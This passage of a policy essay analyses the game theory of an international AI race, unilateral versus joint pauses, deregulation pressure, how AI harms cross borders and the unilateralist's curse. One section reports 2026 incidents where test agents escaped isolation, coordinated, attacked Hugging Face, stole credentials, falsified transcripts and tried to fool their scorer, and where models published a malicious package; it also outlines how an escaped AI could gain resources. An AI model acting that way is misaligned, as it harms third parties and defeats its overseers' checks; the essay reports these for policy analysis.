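Roussel and colleagues gave both countries the same *C* and left differences in belief for later work. Countries have different AI policies because they disagree, so it is more relevant to give each its own *C*. Suppose two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all race. One considers a catastrophe 10 times as bad as the prize is good, and the other considers it exactly as bad as the prize is good.

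Neither country's choice depends on what its rival does. The cautious country pauses because its 10 is above 8.9, and the permissive country races because its 1 is below 1.6. The split is therefore stable, and each country follows its own worldview, as a defender of pluralism would want, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%.

The cautious country's pause mainly helps its rival. The permissive country's expected payoff rises from 0.28, if both race, to 0.57, while the cautious country's rises only from −1.08 to −1.04. If both paused, each would get 0.5. Compared with that, racing alone gains the permissive country just 0.07 and leaves the cautious country 1.54 worse off. A modest payment from the cautious country to the permissive one in return for pausing could therefore leave both better off than when only one pauses, if they could negotiate the deal and trust each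 other to keep it.

Suppose the cautious country's *C* is 5, meaning it thinks catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good. It would gladly pause alongside a pausing rival, but it still races against a racing one because 5 is well below 8.9. Both countries then race, and the risk is 15%. The stance of moderately worried countries depends most on their rival's, and there are probably more of these countries than very worried ones.

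Even the small benefit of a lone pause depends on the model's unusual definition of "pause". If a pause is a real halt, the pausing country cannot win and its racing rival always does, with the same 15% chance of catastrophe as when both race. Against a racing rival, pausing then yields −0.15*C* and racing yields 0.425 − 0.15*C*, so racing is better no matter how large *C* is. A mutual halt would still hold if *C* were above about 5.7 for both countries, since breaking it would yield 0.85 − 0.15*C* and keeping it would yield 0. A lone halt would need another justification, such as a moral refusal to take part or the hope that the rival will follow.

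The model has other limits, most of which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that each country moves once and that the race ends when one of them has superintelligence, although the loser might still build its own and create a second danger. They expect pausing to be worthwhile in fewer situations when more than two countries are racing. They also treat each country as a single actor, although an American president, for example, has to think about the next election.

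Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perceived *C* is rising. They cite expert statements, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. These show concern, but none shows that a government is willing to give up a lead, and the poll covers only one of the two main rivals.

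### Whether a country has to distrust its rival

People who say a pause is impossible usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race face this dilemma if *C* is below 1.6. Above that value, the problem is trust, because each country would keep a pause if it expected the other to.

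Researchers disagree about which game describes the real race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, presents a model that covers both possibilities, according to Roussel and colleagues. The model accounts for what countries earn from AI along the way and what they believe about its costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, found that adding risks that accumulate as AI advances could create conditions for cooperation.

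In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing are reasons to cooperate. People who want the United States to race generally assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If so, a rival about to lose the race would have strong reasons to start a war, and a winner that lost control of its system would not survive either. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. Their conclusion depends on governments seeing the danger as they do, because a government that thinks loss of control is very unlikely can accept both assumptions and still want to race.

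In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the prisoner's dilemma view of racing, arguing that racing brings less benefit than its supporters expect. When one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too, so it may gain no lead. Supporters instead treat the rival's behaviour as given. The effect on rivals matters most to countries in the Trust world, where a government that announces a race can cause the behaviour it says it is responding to.

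Laboratory evidence suggests that a rival's behaviour can push people towards unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain these choices.

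Unsafe players in the experiment endangered only themselves, but the players still influenced one another. Similar pressure could push a cautious country to abandon a rule on military or medical AI that was protecting its citizens well. Governments act more slowly and have more advisers than the participants did, though, so the effect on them may be a different size.

### Seeing a rival stop

A model with a single move leaves out the fact that governments watch each other for years and can change course. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that each keep developing until they decide to stop for good, and suggested that the model might also describe the United States and China. In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends only on the more advanced firm.

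A firm whose rival has stopped weighs the gain from continuing against the risk of disaster. If another year of development would permanently raise its profits by 10% but bring a 15% risk of disaster, it stops too. If the risk were 5%, it would continue alone. When each firm immediately sees what the other does, the race ends once the risk outweighs the gain, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop as well.

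If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster monitoring can make things worse for a while, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. In all these cases, a pause influences a rival only if the rival can see it and believes it is genuine.

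Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model firms that can slow down and start again. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. Suppose that a year of racing by both firms raises each one's profits by about 10%, and that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the effective risk from racing is above 5% a year. If safety research moved 80% as fast, the threshold would be 2%.

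When the two firms pace, the leader stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the firm behind keeps going at full speed. This can be safe for a while, because the follower adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. Neither firm needs a treaty or a regulator to pace, because each holds back for its own benefit. But at intermediate levels of risk, racing can sustain itself just as well, and which one happens depends on what the firms expect of each other.

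Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their strongest models, because anyone who cheats can build a larger lead before others notice. American companies often keep their best models internal for months. A foreign government watching only public releases might not know that an American pause had begun or ended.

### The argument over pausing alone

Campaigners for a pause mostly want countries to stop together. Astral Codex Ten's early 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who answer every proposal for a joint pause by attacking a unilateral one. It quotes the campaign group PauseAI asking for a treaty that China would also have to sign, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writing that a country should not stop alone and fall behind.

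In *Against SURA*, published in the autumn, Scott Alexander (2026) argued that some people had started to call for stopping AI work unilaterally, a view he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that companies worried about AI should stop even if they expect others to race on, and that worried employees should resign. It also holds that a cautious United States should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expected China to continue.

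Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause. If that fails, he thinks the companies most concerned about safety should build a lead, stop together just before AI becomes superintelligent, and use the lead to make it safe. They should release their system just before less careful competitors overtake them. A six-month lead would give them six months of safety research with help from the most capable AI available. If the careful companies stopped today, they would lose their lead when it was least useful, and careless companies would end up at the frontier. By the same reasoning, a country that paused alone today could lose the chance to pause at a better time later.

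In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had chosen the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving defends a conditional pause, in which one company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to suit its own work and refine the definition with others later. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise "we will pause if you do", because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do.

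The two-country model suggests when Irving's version is worth trying. Suppose both countries consider catastrophe 5 times as bad as the prize is good (*C* = 5), start level and expect to race, so that each expects −0.33. If one pauses briefly and the other follows, each gets 0.5. If the other doesn't follow, the first resumes racing after falling behind by, for example, 0.05, and expects −0.43. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival will follow is above about 11%. But a rival whose *C* is 1 won't follow, so the first country would only lose ground by pausing.

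The disagreement is therefore partly about what rivals believe. If a rival would like to stop but is afraid to go first, a conditional pause can end the race with little loss. Alexander's concern about wasting the lead is stronger when the rival sees little danger. A time limit limits how much of the lead is lost in that case, which is a reason for a government to try a short pause before a long one.

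Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), on the blog thezvi, accepted that it makes sense to work for a worldwide pause while preparing for its failure, and called this Alexander's best point. But Mowshowitz rejected the reasoning that somebody else will build a dangerous technology if you don't, and thought reasonable calls to stop would help both plans. He also reproduced an exchange in which Alexander gave a really good version of the fallback plan at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect researchers to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months.

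Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that the fallback plan amounts to a nationalist race, however carefully its supporters word it. Both the plan's supporters and nationalists think they are the good side, that powerful AI is dangerous, and that they should therefore build it first. Buterin used an idea from Alexander's own earlier writing, that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. A race helps whoever is fastest, and a mistaken government can justify racing as easily as a wise one.

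This objection matters for hedging because the case for letting countries differ begins from doubt about which worldview is correct, and a country that races because it trusts only itself with the technology has set that doubt aside. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that a mutual pause that includes governments is still the first choice and a pause among the careful companies is the second. Alexander accepts that the companies may fail to agree on a pause.

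### How long an American pause could last

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average gap of seven months based on model release dates. The ChinaTalk article suggests adding two months, because American companies often hold back their best models while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

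China's position in AI depends partly on following the United States closely. According to the think tank IFP, American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese companies, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that gap by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk adds other benefits of following, such as buying training data months later at a much lower price, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them.

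An American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change or might even widen. A limit on computing power would shrink the American lead more, though less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, and each of the four doublings contributes equally, then American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of lead.

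A complete American halt would be different, because China could continue past the point where the Americans stopped. China would catch up in about seven months at its present pace, or in as much as 13 or 14 months if it had to rely on its own computing power. Until then, it would develop no capability that an American AI system had not already shown, like the safe follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The United States could therefore pause for several months before losing its lead, and use that time to find out whether China would join.

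These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Evidence about distillation is scarce, and the gap seems narrowest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own. Alibaba's attempt to copy American models involved 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data such efforts collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences last, China will fall further behind and an American pause could run longer. But the pause would have to be shorter if Chinese companies learn to automate AI research with the coding models they have.

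While China remains behind, a Chinese pause would affect the AI frontier much less than an American one, but it could change American politics. It would greatly weaken the most common American argument against pausing, which is fear of China.

### Deregulating to keep up

Racing also affects ordinary rules, long before any government considers a pause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals. US Vice President Vance expressed this belief at the 2025 Paris AI summit, where he said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The Trump administration also pressed allies to loosen their rules, which directly reduces the variety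 of policies in the world.

Abiri argues that giving up oversight makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down a great deal, and winning makes a country safer. On the first condition, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The gap has not closed since, and Chinese companies are still months behind. But if the gap is seven months, a rival matches each American advance within about that time, so a country that scraps a rule to advance sooner gains a temporary advantage and may lose the rule for good.

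Whether the second claim holds depends on the rule. Abiri cites research on environmental regulation, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness, and companies that say clear rules make their work easier. This evidence suggests that countries can keep many different safety rules without falling behind, and that governments sometimes drop them because of a fear the evidence doesn't support. It does not help the case for a pause, which is meant to slow development.

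Abiri answers the third claim by arguing that an unregulated race leaves every country exposed to cyberattacks, disinformation and, later, biological weapons and systems that nobody can control. If a rival keeps racing, one government's restraint may well fail to remove the dangers that start with a foreign developer. But that is a poor argument against rules on a country's own hospitals, power grid and laboratories, because those rules protect its citizens whatever the rival does.

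There are signs of racing in both the United States and China. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute, objecting to a ban on superintelligence, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach it with more than $53 billion of investment.

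Even so, one company's plan is weak evidence of a government's. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and campaigner David Krueger thinks it has shown more interest than the United States in slowing down. If China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, American officials who deregulate to beat China may be starting the race they fear.

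Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race could lead to war. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side may misjudge the other's strength. A country that expects to fall far behind may attack while it still can, particularly if it fears its rival's AI will find its nuclear submarines. Some analysts think countermeasures would protect the submarines, but a government in a crisis may still act on the fear.

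A split can create the same danger. If only one bloc develops more capable AI, power shifts towards it, and the bloc that paused has to decide whether to accept the shift. The pausing bloc may also believe that the other is about to kill everybody. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, Habryka said that a country should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Fudenberg and Koh note that other writers have suggested the United States and China could keep each other in check by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. Jurisdictional pluralism can last only if the most worried country tolerates what the least cautious one is doing, and it is less likely to do so the more seriously it takes its own worldview.

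## When one country's AI can harm everyone

A country that pauses AI development protects its people from accidents in its own laboratories. Its remaining risk from countries that continue depends on how an AI disaster would spread, which varies with the kind of disaster.

Governments largely agree on what to worry about. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four dangers that recur across very different political systems: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't reliably predict or control. Manipulation crosses borders too, but it is hard to see one campaign ruining every country at once. The other three could do more damage, and openly released models could make them more likely.

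### How the harm would travel

Cyberattacks cross borders most easily, because a server abroad is as easy to reach as one next door and the same software runs almost everywhere. A flaw in a common operating system affects every hospital that uses it. But a country can do a lot to protect itself by searching its own systems for flaws before attackers do, fixing them quickly, keeping backups offline, and separating its power grid's controls from the internet.

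In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that the early internet brought computer worms that did billions of dollars of damage. Society responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, yet they became core tools of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and many schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are still poorly defended. Countries can usually recover from a cyberattack, but a long failure of the power grid or an intrusion into nuclear command systems could do permanent harm.

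An engineered disease would travel with people, and closing a border would probably only delay it. AI would contribute much earlier, by helping somebody choose or design a pathogen. That person would still need materials, equipment, and laboratory skills that are hard to learn from a text. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend controlling those later steps by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These controls work whether or not the attacker used AI.

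However, an attacker can choose where to work, so a state that screens every order gains little if the attacker can buy the same materials in a state that screens none. Once an outbreak begins, a country's protection depends on how quickly it detects the disease and on its stocks of masks, tests and vaccines. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

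An openly released model can be copied across borders, and its developer can't recall it. Someone who misuses it may live in the country they harm, where police can investigate and laboratory controls still apply, but that country's government can't undo the release. Open release mainly worsens the other dangers by increasing the number of people who can attempt a cyberattack or make a pathogen. It also gives defenders a tool that no foreign company can switch off.

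The evidence is thinnest on loss of control, where one careless developer might matter most. A system that escaped would need internet access, computers to run on, and probably accounts and money, all of which it could look for in any country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the conditions for this danger as capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. The best place to stop an escape is the laboratory, where staff can isolate a system, monitor it and guard its weights. A foreign government controls none of this and can only make its own networks harder to enter and require its cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

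### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers but could fetch software packages from a service inside OpenAI. They found they could also use the service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

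Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Without being told to, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, running commands on its servers and stealing credentials. Many had tasks with no solution, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 OpenAI tasks in the set, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not include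 the check they were trying to get around.

OpenAI was slow to notice. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using an earlier message board, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know about it. They rebuilt the package service, which happened to wipe the board, and agents set up a new one within days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI, whose systems had carried it out. If the two had been government agencies in rival countries, the victim could easily have mistaken the accident for a deliberate attack.

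On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. It disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner's mistake had left it connected. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

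In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the environment as simulated, despite clear signs that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

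Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An American company had built the model and a British agency was running it, so rules in either country might have prevented the harm.

These cases are good evidence that AI failures can spread beyond where they start. An ordinary test was enough to cause harm, and the victims had no say in how the developers ran it. OpenAI's agents had also reached an Australian government portal, and anyone in any country could have installed the package from PyPI.

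These cases are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The models had instructions to hack and ran without their usual safeguards. The damage was limited, and people stopped it. In its four cases, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and they had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, not people. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity, so their work can't show how common such behaviour is.

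Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards disaster does not establish the next. A local failure has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and survivors have to be unable to recover. In the incidents of 2026, local failures occurred and there was some spreading. People intervened late but successfully, and nobody tested recovery on a large scale.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open ones, would soon have similar abilities. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last such warning. Hugging Face's response also supports the case for open models. According to The Record, usage policies had blocked its forensic work, so it analysed the attack with an open model on its own computers.

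### The most optimistic judge decides

Suppose five jurisdictions are each considering whether to allow the same step, such as training a system far more capable than any before it. The step is too dangerous, but each jurisdiction has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 41%, and if the harm is global, one jurisdiction's mistake harms everyone.

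Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If *N* independent judges each have a probability *p* of mistakenly deciding to act, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches certainty as *N* grows. This can happen even if no judge is selfish or biased towards acting. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, believing they would do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't, but his release was enough to start a plague.

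The chance of a mistake also depends on how bad the step is. Bostrom and colleagues considered an initiative with a true value of −1, assessed by judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each judge has about a 16% chance of approving it, and with four judges the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Because moderately bad ideas often find a supporter and clearly terrible ones seldom do, the unilateralist's curse is most relevant to steps in AI development whose danger is unclear.

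The 41% assumes that the five jurisdictions make their mistakes independently and act alone. Changing either assumption changes the result a great deal.

| How the five jurisdictions decide | Chance that the dangerous step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each alone, with independent errors | 41% |
| Each alone, with half of each one's errors from a source they all share | 28% |
| Each alone, with identical evidence and reasoning | 10% |
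| By a majority vote that all five obey | 0.9% |
| By one joint estimate from pooled evidence | 0.2% |

If five governments rely on the same experts, they tend to be right or wrong together. This lowers the chance that at least one makes a given mistake, but it raises the chance that all five do, from 1 in 100,000 when their errors are independent to 1 in 10 when they are identical. Shared opinions therefore make different policies a weaker hedge when harm stays local, but they help when harm is global, because one country's mistake then does as much damage as five.

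Sharing evidence is much better than sharing opinions. The last row assumes that the five estimates are equally reliable and have independent, normally distributed errors. The errors then partly cancel, so the average is wrong far less often than any single estimate. In practice, governments may keep their evidence secret, and they may still disagree after seeing all of it.

A government that can't consult others can still allow for the curse. Its approval changes the outcome only if every other government has declined, which is a reason to doubt its judgement. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, a lone judge should act on any estimate of an initiative's value above zero, but each of four judges should act only if the estimate is above 1, the size of a typical error.

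National law doesn't solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that individuals defer to laws and institutions, but point out that the same problem then arises between nations, because the nation that rates an initiative most highly is most likely to allow it. Scientists have sometimes done better by agreeing to wait. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped certain genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the dangers, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

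A vote between countries would need a rule about who takes part. If only countries able to build frontier AI could vote, the vote would exclude countries that had thought the technology too dangerous to develop. Bostrom and colleagues suggest this would skew the result towards going ahead.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one country can block a good step. If five jurisdictions must all consent and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. A treaty that let any member veto the end of a worldwide pause would have this flaw. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that many valuable advances came from people who defied the majority.

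The model also does not describe every reason for going ahead. It assumes that all the judges care about the common good and differ only in their estimates. A government that proceeds because it expects to gain power, or because it cares less about the people at risk, is closer to Weitzman's free driver than to a judge who has made a wrong estimate, and better evidence might not change its decision.

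### The case against any national hedge

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the strongest position against relying on different national policies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group, anywhere, builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder).

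If they are right, a split has none of the advantages its defenders expect. Everyone dies, including people in the cautious countries, so nobody can learn from the failed experiment, and any benefits the bold country exports are short-lived. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page from the campaign around the book, therefore concludes that it is "not useful" for only one country to ban the advance of AI within its borders. The campaign wants a monitored treaty between the major powers. If a state kept developing the technology, the signatories might have to use military force, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*.

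For the argument to hold, somebody must be able to build superintelligence while its workings remain poorly understood, the system must end up pursuing goals that its makers did not intend, it must gain enough power to kill everyone, and every defence must fail. The break-ins of 2026 make the second condition somewhat easier to believe, because the agents did things that their developers had not asked for, but provide little evidence about the last two.

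Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs its own explanation, since people live in many places under different conditions and some could probably adapt even after a worldwide disaster. This is a good reply to predictions that an accident or a collapse of infrastructure would kill everyone. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because a superintelligent system acting against people could look for survivors, which a power cut or an epidemic can't do.

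Even people who think Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong have to decide how to hedge against their being right. Only a worldwide halt would do that, and a halt is the kind of uniform policy that different national policies were meant to avoid. If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, a halt would deprive everyone of the benefits of more capable AI, and enforcing it could start a war. People who disagree about the argument are therefore also likely to disagree about whether it is cautious for countries to have different policies.

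### How preparation could keep harm local

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on the world depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for ways to reduce risk besides aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands. They want many defences, and they call society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of them.

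In the Knight essay, Kapoor and Narayanan distrust policies that depend on keeping dangerous AI scarce. Nuclear controls had a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but in their view AI has nothing comparable, and openly available models are only months behind the best. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat a policy of scarcity, and a country that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. They accept that delays can help, for instance when testing before release gives defenders time to prepare.

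Resilience could restore part of the hedge that different national policies provide. Suppose that malicious software would disable hospital computers everywhere for 30 days. The attack would still reach a country that had tested its backups, but that country might restore its hospitals in two days, whatever policy had produced the software. Detecting a disease early or keeping spare parts for a power grid could limit harm in the same way.

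People are likely to spend too little on such preparation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the costs of investing in resilience fall on a few while the benefits are spread among many. A hospital pays for its own backups, but other hospitals also gain when it stops an infection from spreading. Similarly, an outbreak that one country detects early is less dangerous to the rest. Mengesha proposes borrowing methods from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, such as advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent bodies to coordinate responses. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments find this work difficult because it needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies. They describe the American record as underwhelming.

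The case for resilience is strongest against people who misuse AI, since they have limited resources and have to work in the physical world. Societies have often adapted to criminals' use of new tools, but they have never defended themselves against a system more capable than all the defenders. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open-ended work remains hard for AI, citing tests in which expert reviewers rejected research papers by frontier AI agents. But those tests covered the models of 2026, and preparation that works against those models may not work against their successors.

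A country that pauses also has to consider where its defensive tools will come from. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, notes that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities. Attackers abroad could obtain newer systems than a pausing country has. The pausing country could buy defensive models from countries that proceed, but it would then rely on foreign companies for its protection. Open models would reduce that dependence, though attackers could use them too.

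### Which countries' pauses would matter

Some people accept that pausing alone can't keep a country safe but still think it lowers the danger for the world. A pause could leave fewer developers, delay dangerous systems, or keep part of humanity out of their reach. How much it helps depends heavily on which country pauses.

Few countries host the companies that build the most advanced AI. China and the United States together outspend the rest of the world on AI, according to Chatham House. American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, according to Stanford AI Index figures in Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reported in spring 2026 that only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model costs, and that two American ones, OpenAI and Anthropic,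 were leading. Spending is an imperfect guide to capability, since Chinese companies have built strong models for less. Even so, a pause in most countries would not directly change the danger.

If developers' accidents are independent, fewer developers means less danger. If five developers each have a 10% chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one such error is 41%. With four developers it is 34%, and with two it is 19%. An American pause could remove several developers at once. The reduction in risk would be smaller if their staff and customers moved to the remaining companies and helped them go faster, and it would disappear if all the developers' accidents had a shared cause.

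A pause can also give safety researchers more time, provided that it stops the leaders. Suppose a new kind of system would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrived today, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining danger. A two-year delay would lower the chance to about 16%, and better defences would lower it further. But if the United States stopped alone, the delay could be shorter than two years, because China might reach the American frontier within seven to 14 months, by the estimates that ChinaTalk used. ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a ban on new data centres in the United States alone as unilateral disarmament.

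A surviving reserve is a country that stood apart and could rebuild after a disaster elsewhere. Halting AI training does very little to create one. A country that paused training but relied on the same software and foreign networks as everyone else would suffer much the same failures. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models and infrastructure. To serve as a reserve, a country would need to be able to run its hospitals, farms and power stations without foreign AI. It could prepare for that without pausing, though a country used to doing without the newest systems might find it easier.

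The value of such a reserve depends on the disaster. It could matter a great deal after a collapse of infrastructure or trade, since the survivors would have working institutions and skilled people. It might also help if people elsewhere gradually handed so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a permanent loss of this kind as a catastrophe even if everyone stays alive. A country that had kept people in charge would at least preserve an alternative, though a much richer and better armed neighbour might not leave it alone. Distance and early border closures might help against an engineered pandemic, but a reserve would not help at all against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

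Countries without frontier developers still have some influence. Most advanced chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a decision in Taiwan about chip exports could slow frontier AI far more than a ban on training models there. Other countries can help to make AI safer. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues treat safety as a global public good, one that everybody can benefit from without using it up. Once published, a method for detecting deception in models helps every country, including those that paid nothing towards it, so most countries have a reason to let others fund the work.

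The United States and China could be exceptions, because each has so much to lose that paying for safety research may be worthwhile even if nobody else contributes. Economists call such actors a privileged group. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may intensify the AI race, and that sharing safety research can spread dangerous capabilities. They also don't want talk of shared responsibility to excuse the leading developers and their governments.

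Britain has no leading AI developer of its own, but its AI Security Institute tests American models, and in August it reported the incident with Mythos 5 on the live internet. Governments in a similar position can probably reduce the danger from frontier AI more by testing foreign models and publishing what they learn than by pausing development at home.

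## Common minimums with national variety above them

Governments can agree on common minimums for the few AI policy decisions that could badly harm people abroad and leave each jurisdiction to settle the rest. A common minimum is a rule that every participating jurisdiction keeps and that any of them may go beyond.

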